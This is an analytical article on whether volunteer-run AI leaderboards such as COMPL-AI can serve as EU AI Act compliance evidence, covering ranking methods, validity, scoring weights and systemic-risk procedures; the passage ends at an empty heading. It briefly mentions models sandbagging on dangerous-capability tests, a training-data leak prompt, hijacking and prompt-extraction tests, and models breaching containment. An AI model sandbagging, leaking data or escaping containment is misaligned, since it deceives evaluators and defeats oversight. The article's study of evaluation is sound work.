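# Volunteer-Run AI Leaderboards as Evidence of Regulatory Compliance

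## What a leaderboard is and what counts as compliance evidence

An AI leaderboard is a public, regularly updated ranking of AI models by test score or by people's votes. University groups and online communities started several of the best-known ones to help researchers and programmers choose a model. Regulators and buyers have since become interested in test results too. The European Union's AI Act requires some developers to produce them, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends testing in its guidance, and a government department can demand results in a contract. A company whose model ranks high on a respected leaderboard will want to include that ranking in its compliance file, because it costs nothing and looks independent. Whether a regulator or buyer should give the ranking any weight depends on how it was produced and what the relevant rule requires.

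### From test questions to a rank

Most leaderboards are based on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)* (Zhao, Bangash and colleagues, 2024), a study of 1,045 leaderboards for large AI models, divides a benchmark into five parts: the task, the protocol for running the test, the raw data, the reference answers (the "ground truth") and the metric that turns a model's answers into a number. Researchers write some test questions themselves or ask experts for them, but some benchmarks reuse material from crowdworkers, Reddit or trivia websites (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*).

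The people who write a leaderboard's questions often have no part in running the models. On 62% of the leaderboards that Zhao and colleagues studied, the operator can take scores from papers, from developers' own documentation or from whoever sends them in. On 41%, the operator or a judge acting for the leaderboard runs each model on the test. On 9%, the developer runs the model and submits its answers for marking, and on under 3%, votes between pairs of models decide the order. (Some leaderboards mix methods, so the shares add up to more than 100%.) Papers With Code distorts these figures because it hosted 566 of the leaderboards and let registered users add, change or delete scores. Without it, only about one leaderboard in six takes in outside scores, and roughly nine in ten run the models centrally. The source of a score matters for a compliance file because a score that the developer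 supplied is still the developer's own claim, even when someone else publishes it.

A leaderboard can rank models simply by sorting their scores. On a voting site, a visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Some pairs of models are compared more often than others, so the operator has to estimate each model's strength before ranking them. The usual method, Bradley–Terry, assumes that model A, with strength *a*, beats model B, with strength *b*, with probability 1/(1 + e^(*b*−*a*)). If their strengths are equal, each has an even chance of winning; if A's strength is 1 higher, it wins about 73% of the time. The operator computes the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. In 2024 Chatbot Arena, a prominent voting site, set a model's rank at one plus the number of models statistically better than it, so every model with exactly two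 statistically better models ranked third.

### Who runs them

A volunteer-maintained leaderboard is run by academics or a community without a legal mandate, accreditation or a contract to keep it going. Stanford University's HELM is an academic example. COMPL-AI is mostly academic too. Two research institutions, ETH Zurich and INSAIT, built it with the company LatticeFlow AI to test models against the AI Act. *VERA* (2026), a paper on a dashboard for similar assessments, notes that the EU does not fund COMPL-AI and that its makers say it is not official auditing software.

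Non-profit organisations and consortia have staff and a governing board, so there is at least someone to complain to. In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, for example, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact describes a public benchmark it is building that outsiders can audit. Companies run leaderboards too, either as a business or to draw users to another product. Public bodies are the fourth kind of operator, and the only one that can have a legal mandate to test. NIST, for instance, publishes comparative results for face recognition software.

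A leaderboard's operator can change category. Chatbot Arena began as a university project and is now a company called Arena. The change matters for evidence because evaluators may face conflicts of interest when they take payment from the developers they evaluate or sell them services (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*). A citation to a ranking therefore needs a date and the name of whoever ran the leaderboard on that date.

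### What the law asks for

The AI Act puts most of its duties on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. These duties differ between high-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI models. High-risk systems either do a sensitive job listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applicants or marking exams, or form part of a product that EU safety law already covers (Annex I), such as a lift. They must go through a conformity assessment, in which the provider or an officially designated body shows that the system meets the Act's requirements. General-purpose models can do a wide range of tasks and fit into many products. Their providers must document them, and providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", have extra duties that include testing.

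The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards on how providers should comply were late. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). The dates for general-purpose models did not change.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices |
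| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's power to fine those providers |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans concerning non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in Annex III |
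| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Other high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. In December 2026, providers of general-purpose models already need evidence that will satisfy a regulator, while makers of an exam-marking tool have another year. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the missing standards will create a presumption of conformity once the EU publishes them in its Official Journal, meaning that anyone who follows them is legally presumed to comply unless someone shows otherwise.

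NIST's guidance, by contrast, is voluntary. Procurement rules bind through the contract, so a supplier that signs terms requiring a test result must achieve that result. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that US public law, including procurement law, already gives government the authority to require rigorous and continuing evaluation. They sharply criticize static benchmarks for revealing little about real-world performance.

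### From a score to a legal claim

Six linked elements turn a score into compliance evidence: a requirement set by a rule, the property it names (such as accuracy), a test chosen for that property, the particular version of the model tested, a result with a margin of error, and an accountable person who vouches for all of it.

The evidence is usually weakest in the connection between the property and the test used to measure it. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking what exactly a developer claims, what the developer tested, and whether the two match. It distinguishes five kinds of validity. Content validity means that the test covers all the relevant cases, and criterion validity means that its results agree with an established measure. Construct validity is the degree to which the test measures the property it is said to measure. External validity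 means that the result holds in other settings, and consequential validity means that the evaluation takes account of what happens when people act on the scores.

The researchers apply this to GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions that experts with doctorates answer correctly only 65% of the time. A high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer specialised multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It gives weaker support to claims about specialised science in general, since the test leaves out medicine and engineering and has no open-ended questions. It offers little support for the claim that the model has general reasoning ability, which is the claim that tends to appear in press releases. The researchers acknowledge that these ratings are their own judgement, but other raters would probably also find little support for the claim about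 general reasoning.

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) applies the same requirement to each step separately. Its example is a law firm that wants to let an AI assistant draft legal memos. To show that the assistant can do the firm's own work, the firm needs observations from its own task, kept separate from the material it used in development. Test questions from several areas of law do not show this. The example also sets a 3% tolerance for defective work and a 95% confidence level, which the firm must choose and defend because no benchmark supplies them.

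Suppose a company sells schools a tool that marks essays, using a language model ranked second on a popular leaderboard. The AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which for this tool means agreement with trained examiners. The company therefore runs the finished tool on 2,000 essays that examiners have already marked, using the same model version and instructions that schools will get. The tool comes within one mark of the examiners on 91% of the essays, give or take about 1.3 percentage points, and the company's head of compliance signs the file. The evidence is complete without the leaderboard rank. The model would fall to twelfth if ten better models appeared, or rise to first if all the better models were withdrawn, but the tool would mark essays just as well as before.

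Ranks are also noisy, especially near the top. *AI Cartography* (2026) compared models' reported places on a leaderboard with their places after a statistical correction for noise. The broad order held up well (a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 means identical), and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. Of the models in the top 1%, only one did. A buyer can probably trust such a ranking to separate strong models from weak ones, but a tender that depends on the difference between first and fourth place would be decided mostly by chance.

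Even if nobody cheats, a score can lose its connection to a particular model version and become worthless in a compliance file. Zhao and colleagues found that 19% of leaderboards gave no link to a publication, code or website for the models they listed. On one leaderboard, the scores came from a test that showed each model ten worked examples first, although the label said it showed none.

### Four uses of evidence

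How much any of this matters depends on how the result is used. *Screening evidence* is used only to decide whether to look more closely, as when a buyer cuts twenty candidate models to five, or a regulator asks questions about a model whose scores have jumped. Rough data is good enough for this, provided nobody treats a reassuring score as a reason to stop investigating. *Supporting evidence* strengthens a compliance claim that rests mainly on other tests. It adds nothing unless it concerns the property and the model version that the claim covers.

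*Comparative evidence* shows that one model is no more capable or dangerous than another, or that it performs better. Leaderboards suit this use because their operators built them to compare models. Both models must still have taken the same test under the same conditions, and the gap between them must be larger than the margin of error. *Conclusive evidence* settles by itself whether a product meets a requirement. For a leaderboard result to do this, all six links must hold and the rule must make that particular test conclusive. Even a presumption of conformity is not conclusive, because an authority can rebut it.

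### Independence without a mandate

The argument for accepting outside rankings as compliance evidence is that AI companies otherwise dominate the testing of their own models. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) write that the companies that make and sell AI also play a key role in designing and promoting its evaluations, and use the results in their marketing. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (Garcia and Siegel Singh, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) says that safety claims rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they picked, and contrasts this with crash tests for cars. "Entirely" is too strong, since academic leaderboards also test models, but companies do have the larger role. External evaluators, the people or organisations outside the provider that test a model, depend on the provider's goodwill. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for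 Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that they often get limited access and information, and little time. An academic who tests the public version of a model doesn't depend on that goodwill and can publish a bad result. Regulators have few other sources of information, since, according to Dave and colleagues, they cannot observe a developer's capabilities directly and must act on public signals.

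The opposing argument is that independence is all the volunteers have. No law obliges them to correct errors or keep the site running, and they have little control over what developers do with the test. They are also short of money. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post in favour of non-profit evaluators with several funders, says that new benchmarks are complex and expensive to build and that old ones quickly reach saturation, when top models score too close to the maximum for the benchmark to separate them. *The Trust Paradox* (2026), an interview study of computer scientists, found that seven of its eight participants knew of companies gaming benchmarks. It also criticises leaderboards for disclosing too little about their voters and conflicts of interest. The sample is small, though one would expect computer scientists to defend leaderboards. The neutrality of evaluators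 outside the developers can still be questioned. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some have been attacked for their close ties to the effective altruism movement.

The review by Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre but speak only for themselves, bears on both arguments. They started with a 2021 article on benchmarks presented as measuring general ability, followed its references and the papers that cite it, and did the same for each relevant paper they found (snowball sampling). This yielded about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024, more than half of them from 2023 or later. They kept papers whose main subject is the faults of benchmarks and generally left out papers that introduce or apply one. The review is therefore evidence of the ways benchmarks fail, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

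It sorts the faults into nine overlapping groups. Six of them travel with the test, whoever runs it:

- Poor collection, labelling and documentation of data. An X-ray model seemed to detect collapsed lungs but had learned to spot the chest drain that doctors use to treat them.
- Weak construct validity. Bar exam questions are a poor stand-in for a lawyer's work.
- Neglect of social context. Most clinical benchmarks in one study failed to address what medical staff said they needed.
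- Narrow scope. Most benchmarks cover text, safety tests are almost all in English, and a single run often has to stand for a model's ability.
- Rapid development of AI, and with it saturation.
- Unknown risks. The instruction to repeat the word "poem" forever made ChatGPT spill training data, a weakness that existing safety tests could miss.

A provider who swaps a public benchmark for a private one of the same design still faces all of these. The other three groups depend on who is involved. The commercial roots of benchmarking reward high scores over careful tests, which is a reason to favour outsiders. But vetting by popularity is a reason not to rely on them too easily, because a benchmark can become a standard through citations alone, without anyone checking that it suits the purpose.

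Gaming, the ninth group, causes the most trouble for a public ranking. It includes contamination, where test questions or answers reach a model before or during the test, so its score overstates its ability. In 2023, GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming problems that appeared online before 5 September 2021 but none that appeared later. The usual defence is a hidden test set, which the operator keeps from developers so that they cannot train on it. This does not stop sandbagging, which is deliberately scoring below true ability. Researchers have got models to sandbag on tests of dangerous knowledge while performing normally on harmless ones, and a provider that wants to avoid extra duties has a motive to try it.

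Eriksson and colleagues conclude that benchmarking is "currently ill-suited to single-handedly (or primarily) provide" the assurances that policymakers want. If they are right, a benchmark result should not be treated as conclusive evidence for a claim, or even as the main evidence. It could still be used for screening or as supporting evidence. They think regulators need standard benchmarks less than they need a standard method for judging which benchmarks to trust. Volunteers could meet some of the obvious criteria without a mandate or much money, by publishing their scripts and running each test more than once. When other researchers checked 24 leading language benchmarks in 2024, only four came with scripts to reproduce the results, and no more than ten reported repeated runs or statistical significance.

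## COMPL-AI: a university-led scoreboard for the EU AI Act

ETH Zurich, Bulgaria's INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI released COMPL-AI, a free set of tests for language models, in October 2024. Sciena's *How law-abiding is AI?* describes LatticeFlow AI as an ETH spin-off. The three organizations published the code and the results of each test, so outsiders can follow every step from the wording of the law to a model's rank. Many of those steps are open to dispute, and a few affect which model ranks first.

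### From the Act to a score

*COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) begins with six ethical principles in the Act's preamble. It sorts the Act's detailed provisions under these principles and restates the provisions as 18 technical requirements. It includes 27 tests, either existing or newly written, which cover 12 of the requirements.

| Principle | Requirements with tests (number of tests) | Requirements without tests |
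|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | None | None |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness and predictability (5), cyberattack resilience (2) | Corrigibility |
| Privacy and data governance | Training data (2), copyright (1), user privacy (1) | None |
| Transparency | Capabilities (5), interpretability (2), disclosure of AI presence (1), traceability (1) | Explainability, general description, summary of risks, summary of evaluations |
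| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Absence of bias (3), fairness (2) | None |
| Social and environmental well-being | Harmful content (2) | Environmental impact |

Human oversight has no requirements because the researchers decided that it concerns how people deploy a system, not the model inside it. There is no accepted test of corrigibility or explainability for language models. The other four untested requirements are forms for the provider to fill in and summaries of other results.

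Turning the articles into requirements took legal judgement. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law. The researchers instead test whether a model can recite passages from copyrighted books, which it can do even if the provider has a good policy, or fail to do even if the policy is poor. The Act also requires that people who use a high-risk system be able to interpret its output. No tool does this well for large models, so the "interpretability" tests measure whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

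The researchers also combined the duties for high-risk systems, general-purpose models and models with systemic risk. All three sets can apply at once, for instance when a company builds a recruitment tool on one of the most advanced models. But under this reading, an ordinary general-purpose model has no robustness duty of its own, yet poor robustness still lowers its overall COMPL-AI score.

Each test gives a score from 0 to 1. The researchers average the tests within a requirement, then the requirements within a principle, then the principles. They chose simple averages because the Act doesn't rank its requirements, but this still weights the tests very unevenly. If a principle has *r* scored requirements and one of those has *t* tests, each of its tests counts for 1/(5 × *r* × *t*) of the overall score, since five principles have scores. A single robustness test counts for 2%, while the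 copyright test counts for 10% because it is averaged with fewer other tests.

### How robustness became a number

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of robustness, and Article 55 requires adversarial testing of models with systemic risk. Neither article defines robustness or sets a level. The researchers took it to mean that a model should ignore changes in wording that don't matter, notice those that do, and stay consistent. They chose five tests:

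- *Harmless changes.* The model answers 500 general-knowledge questions, then answers them again with typos, synonyms, dialect and seven other kinds of alteration. Its score is the second accuracy divided by the first, capped at 1. A model that gets 30% right both times therefore gets full marks. The models scored between 0.94 and 1.00.
- *Altered questions.* The model sees a passage, a yes/no question with its answer, and a changed question whose answer is the opposite. Scores ran from 0.25 to 0.87.
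- *Altered film reviews.* The model has to notice that a small edit has turned a good review into a bad one, or the reverse. Scores ran from 0.12 to 0.99.
- *Forecasts.* The model predicts something that cannot fall, such as the pole vault record, for five future dates. The score is (1 + *ρ*)/2, where *ρ* is the rank correlation between forecasts and dates, so forecasts in random order would average 0.5. The models scored between 0.57 and 0.78.
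- *Self-contradiction.* The model writes a description and then rewrites each sentence from its bare facts. ChatGPT checks the two versions for contradictions, so one of the products under comparison has a close relative as its judge. Scores ran from 0.67 to 0.87.

GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.90 on the five tests. Claude 3 Opus averaged 0.81, but it has results only for forecasts and self-contradiction because the researchers could not run every test on the closed models. On those two tests, GPT-4 Turbo averages 0.825 and Claude 0.815, so nearly all of the gap comes from the three tests for which Claude has no results.

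Even a complete set of results would describe only the model, whereas Article 15 applies to the finished high-risk system. The score also has no pass mark, and Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge that they can't draw conclusions about compliance from their numbers until official standards exist.

### The first results

The first evaluation covered 12 models, and newer ones have long since replaced them all. The "by principle" column below is the overall score described above. The researchers also published an average that weights every requirement equally.

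| Model | Overall, by principle | Overall, by requirement | Robustness | Cyberattack resilience | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3-70B | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3-8B | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Llama 2-70B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
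| Yi-34B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2-13B | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2-7B | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.51 |

The overall scores are close together partly because every model scored at least 0.96 on two of the five principles, privacy and well-being. The researchers admit that their copyright and privacy tests are largely ineffective because, without access to the training data, they had to guess which books and email addresses a model might have memorised.

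Yi-34B answered correctly only 36% of the time when asked in 74 ways whether it was human. Smaller and older models scored much worse on robustness and resistance to cyberattacks. Qwen1.5-72B scored well on capabilities for an open model but came last on fairness, which supports the researchers' argument that developers had been working on the wrong things, or at least on too few things.

The fairness score needs careful interpretation, though. Half of it comes from asking the model for film recommendations with and without a detail such as the user's religion, and measuring how much the lists overlap. For the other half, the model guesses whether people earn above a certain amount, and loses points if its guesses differ between men and women. Yi-34B and Mistral-7B got a perfect 1.00 on this income test, but a model that put everybody in the same income group would too, because the test doesn't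 measure accuracy. Neither half resembles the decisions about jobs or exams that the Act addresses.

For the closed models, COMPL-AI took several capability scores from the developers' technical reports or other public evaluations instead of measuring them itself.

In February 2025, LatticeFlow AI's *COMPL-AI Identifies Critical Compliance Gaps in DeepSeek Models* reported on two "distilled" models, small ones that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained to imitate its large R1 model. They ranked last on the leaderboard for cybersecurity and below average for bias. They did worse in both areas than the Llama and Qwen models DeepSeek had started from, but better at avoiding toxic text. According to ITPro's *Looking to use DeepSeek R1 in the EU?*, the Llama-based model scored 0.15 for resisting attempts to hijack it or extract its hidden instructions, compared with 0.43 for Llama 2-70B.

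The comparison with the starting models is the most useful part of the study, since it suggests that distillation itself weakened the defences. Despite ITPro's headline, the study provides little evidence about the full-size R1, which it did not test. The Act's duties for general-purpose models would also not take effect for another six months.

### The project in 2026

In March 2026, the *COMPL-AI* code page still listed the project's three founders, ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, as its maintainers. They had rebuilt the suite on Inspect, testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute, and were replacing saturated or contaminated tests. The page gave the number of benchmarks as 23 but listed 27 tasks, nine of them for capabilities. None of the 27 covered copyright, privacy, training data or watermarking (the original test for traceability). A new heading, "societal alignment",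 was not among the 18 requirements.

The maintainers warn that old and new scores are not comparable, even on the same benchmark. For example, on multiple-choice questions, the old suite measured the probability that a model gave each option, while the new one has the model write its answer. A COMPL-AI score is therefore almost meaningless without the suite version. The maintainers were also still updating the mapping from the Act to the tests to include the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models.

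The public leaderboard has had less attention. Its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, LatticeFlow AI's *compl-ai-board*, had two contributors and 14 recorded changes by September 2025, the last in December 2024. LatticeFlow AI sent readers of the DeepSeek study to the project's website for the full results. By November 2026 the company was promoting a different benchmark, on political bias in Chinese models. A provider that wants COMPL-AI scores for a current model will probably have to run the tests itself, which the open code makes possible.

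Newer results exist elsewhere, but they use other methods. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*, on a University of Toronto site, ranks models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4. Its four dimensions come from the AI Act, European human rights case law and the group's own protocols, and include resistance to propaganda and to authoritarian ideas. COMPL-AI also started from the Act, but the two sets of tests differ so much that their shared source is hard to recognize.

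### Weights and missing tests

The models rank differently under COMPL-AI's two averages. Yi-34B is ahead of Mixtral-8x7B when principles count equally and behind it when requirements do. The choice of average matters more when people treat a score as a pass mark. ComplexDiscovery, for instance, told its readers that scores below 0.75 indicate potential risks. By that threshold, five of the 12 models fall short when scores are averaged by principle, and nine when they are averaged by requirement.

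Missing tests can affect which model ranks first. All 12 models got zero for traceability, normally one of four requirements under transparency, because none had a watermark that the researchers could test. Claude 3 Opus also had no interpretability result, so that zero counted for a third of its transparency score instead of a quarter. If Claude had matched GPT-4 Turbo's 0.98 for interpretability, the two would have tied at 0.84 overall.

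At the launch, BusinessWorld's *EU AI Act checker reveals Big Tech's compliance pitfalls* reported Claude in first place with an average of 0.89. Both models average about 0.89 if the watermark zeros are left out, and LatticeFlow AI's change log for the leaderboard shows three fixes that day for a "bug for 0 values". The bug may well explain the difference, and a buyer who copied down the ranking that morning could not have known about it.

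EuroSafeAI has a similar problem. Its certificate for DeepSeek V4 Flash shows one of the four dimensions as "undefined", next to a grade of D. The model's overall score of 71, a B, is the average of the other three. Counting the missing result as zero would lower the score to 53, a C.

The French bank BNP Paribas faced these questions when it built *VERA*, its dashboard for reviewing models with COMPL-AI's requirements. The bank's headline score weights cyberattack resilience at 35%, toxicity at 25%, and privacy and robustness at 20% each. Scores of 70 and above are green. In a trial of four small open models, Mistral 7B came first with 67.0, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B had 66.4 each, and Qwen2.5 7B had 58.9, so none was green. With equal weights, Llama and Gemma would have moved ahead of Mistral, with 71.3 each to its 70.6, and all three would have been green.

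Another weakness of the trial is that two tests gave all four models the same score. Each model got 1.000 for robustness, because the bank's set-up could only run a simpler substitute test, and 0.728 for privacy, because that test scans invented bank documents and doesn't involve the model. These two results contribute about 35 points to every model's score. The bank added labels for substitute tests to the dashboard after a reviewer mistook one for the full test.

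A small user study at the bank suggests that a tidy display can hide such gaps. Ten people, nine of them AI researchers, answered 42 of 60 questions correctly with the dashboard and 27 with the raw files. They always used the raw files first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. But when asked how many tests had been run, seven answered correctly from the files and only three from the dashboard.

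### Who decides what the law means

Guldimann and colleagues chose the requirements, the tests and how to average the scores, and the maintainers decide what changes. Outsiders may propose new tests and new readings of the Act. INSAIT (2024) reports that its founder, the ETH professor Martin Vechev, invited researchers, developers and regulators at the launch to refine the mapping. However, the project's instructions for contributors cover code formatting and software tests, and include no procedure for a provider who thinks the maintainers have misread Article 15. The licence lets the provider copy the code and publish a rival version, but doing so would not change the official leaderboard.

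BNP Paribas found that even an internal dispute of this kind takes a lot of work to settle if the method is hard to change. In the first version of its dashboard, each disagreement over a weight required new code, a review and a software release. The bank then moved the weights into separate files with a version history and recorded the weights used in each run. Keeping these records is a sensible minimum for any score in a compliance file, because they let a reader see whether the method changed between two results.

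LatticeFlow AI's commercial interests make it more important who controls the leaderboard. Three of the paper's 12 authors work at the company, including its chief executive, Petar Tsankov. The company's account hosts the leaderboard, and the company announced the DeepSeek evaluation as its own work, though INSAIT describes it as a joint study. LatticeFlow AI also sells AI testing and governance services, so it benefits when a well-known model is found to have "critical compliance gaps", since worried customers may want help. There is no sign that this affected a score, and anyone can rerun the tests on an open model to check. But commercial interests can also influence which models get tested, which results get a press release and how the company describes them.

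Descriptions of COMPL-AI have changed. Besides the disclaimer about official auditing software, the researchers' paper states that nobody should treat COMPL-AI's interpretations or results as legally binding, and that the researchers are not affiliated with any EU government body. It says their main aim is to help providers assess their own models, "not to present a public leaderboard". LatticeFlow AI's *Turn Regulations into Evidence-Based Compliance*, a sales page, offers "hard evidence to prove compliance" and presents COMPL-AI as "Welcomed by the EU AI Office", the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

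Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, welcomed the study and platform "as a first step in translating the EU AI Act into technical requirements" and said they would help providers implement the Act. He did not approve any test, weight or score, or say that a regulator would accept the results.

The researchers were less cautious elsewhere in the same paper, where they concluded that none of the models complied with the Act, mainly because their developers disclosed too little about training data, and that nobody could therefore build a high-risk system on them. Both are legal conclusions, and neither is based on the benchmarks.

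### How COMPL-AI compares with other compliance checkers

Most tools for checking compliance with the Act run no tests. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) found 45 such tools and selected 12 that were public, reasonably popular and up to date with the final text. Eight are questionnaires, two are chatbots, and two, including COMPL-AI, analyse technical material. The researchers wrote six scenarios, from a spam filter to emotion recognition at work, and ran each through the eight questionnaires, producing 48 reports. Separately, two people checked which of 18 articles each of the 12 tools covered.

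Ten tools covered the rules on prohibited practices and on what counts as high-risk. Only four or five covered each of Articles 9 to 15, which set out the duties for high-risk systems, such as data governance, human oversight and robustness. Six questionnaires that adapt to the user's answers, including the Commission's own, covered none of these articles. COMPL-AI, by contrast, covered six of the seven but could not be used to determine whether a system was prohibited or high-risk.

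The study also found plain mistakes. One questionnaire treated all real-time biometric identification as prohibited, although the ban covers only its use for law enforcement in public places. One chatbot classified the same system as prohibited when running on GPT-4o and as high-risk when running on GPT-5. In another conversation, a chatbot classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer after the user objected. None of the 12 tools checked whether the user's information made sense. In the reports, 65% of sentences contained a hedge such as "may", though some of this hedging is appropriate legal caution. Only half of the questionnaires worked out whether the user was a provider or had some other role.

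These examples can't be turned into error rates, because the researchers did not try to establish the right legal answer for every case. The coverage figures also slightly overstate how much COMPL-AI tests. Tao and colleagues started their list of articles from the COMPL-AI paper, and they count the article on human oversight as covered even though COMPL-AI's makers found nothing to test directly and measured the model's confidence instead. They did not rerun COMPL-AI's benchmarks, so the study can't show whether its scores are right. They advise companies to use all such tools for orientation and not as evidence of compliance. That seems fair for the questionnaires, which only return what the user typed in, but it is slightly harsh on COMPL-AI, which produces new information about a model.

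### Is an open reading better than none?

COMPL-AI's defenders can point out that somebody has to turn "appropriate" into a number, and that the official standards are late. Without a public attempt, each provider would privately choose whatever measure suited it. Openness also makes correction possible. The problems with weights and missing tests described above are visible only because the researchers published their sub-scores, and BNP Paribas could replace the weights because it could see them.

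This is a good argument for publishing the tests and the mapping, but a much weaker one for publishing a single score. Hardly anyone who sees "0.74" in a news story will look up how many tests the model missed, and a provider with a poor score has nobody to appeal to if it disputes the reading of the law behind it. The researchers could keep nearly all the benefits of openness by reporting the 12 requirements separately, marking any gaps, and dropping the overall average.

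COMPL-AI is most useful in a compliance file as screening evidence. A score of 0.15 for resisting hijacking is a good reason to investigate before deployment, but a score of 0.99 for copyright doesn't justify less scrutiny. A provider could also use individual results as supporting evidence if it ran the current suite on its own model version, recorded the suite version, and picked tests that fit the claim. The test of whether a model admits to being an AI fits the corresponding duty in Article 50 quite well, while the film recommendation test would add almost nothing to a claim about fair hiring. A provider could use individual tests as comparative evidence too, but it would have to work out the margin of error, which the published tables leave out. The overall rank is too sensitive to weights and gaps to serve as comparative evidence. No COMPL-AI result is conclusive, since the suite has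 no pass mark and no rule gives its scores legal effect.

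## Using public benchmarks to decide which models pose systemic risk

COMPL-AI is an unofficial reading of the AI Act, but the Act itself mentions benchmarks in its rules on systemic risk. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties are expensive, so it matters a good deal how models are classified. The amount of computing used in training currently decides most cases, though academic tests could decide some of the others.

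### Two ways into the class

Under the European Commission's current text of *Article 51*, a model is classified as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", judged by suitable methods "including indicators and benchmarks". Article 3 defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

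Alternatively, the Commission can decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact. It must then consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu): the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute, the types of input and output, benchmarks and other evaluations of capability, reach among businesses, and the number of registered end-users. Benchmarks are therefore one consideration among several, and *Recital 111*, in the Act's preamble, calls for an overall assessment.

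Benchmarks matter most when training compute is a poor guide to a model's capabilities. A company might use fewer than 10^25 operations to train a model that performs as well as the leading ones, for example because it used better data. *Art. 52 AI Act*, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the capability condition. That condition covers more than compute, so the provider of a small but excellent model may have to notify the Commission without having any official way to find out that it must.

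Conversely, if a model took a lot of compute but turned out mediocre, its provider can contest the classification. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists benchmark results among the evidence the provider may use. The burden of proof is on the provider, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Commission* (2025).

### Can a leaderboard result start the process?

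The Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office. Under *Article 90*, the panel may send the office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51. The alert must name the provider's point of contact and give the facts and reasons, and it can include information the panel gathered itself. "Reason to suspect" is a low standard, and Article 90 does not exclude public rankings as a source. If a cheaply trained model suddenly ranked near the top of several well-run leaderboards, a panel member could reasonably look into it.

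The leaderboard's operator cannot send the alert, however. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the panel's rulebook, lets members prepare an alert on their own initiative but requires a majority of the panel, currently 31 of 60 members, to approve it. If three members ask, the chair can have a hearing organised to gather evidence, where an operator could explain its results. Once the AI Office has a complete alert, it has two weeks to close it or decide on further steps, such as demanding information or evaluating the model.

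Article 52(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 52.4*, oddly mentions designation after an alert about a concrete risk but not after an alert that a model meets the conditions in Article 51. This probably makes little difference, since the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative.

The procedure has had a slow start. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission would rely on these alerts during the year before its enforcement powers began in August 2026. But the Commission appointed the panel only in June 2026, so nobody could send an alert for ten of those twelve months. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that in November the members were still working out the scope of their first work on evaluations. By then they had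 made their first contribution to enforcement, questions for OpenAI and Anthropic, in response to models breaching containment rather than to test scores. The report mentions no qualified alert.

### The proposed set of tests

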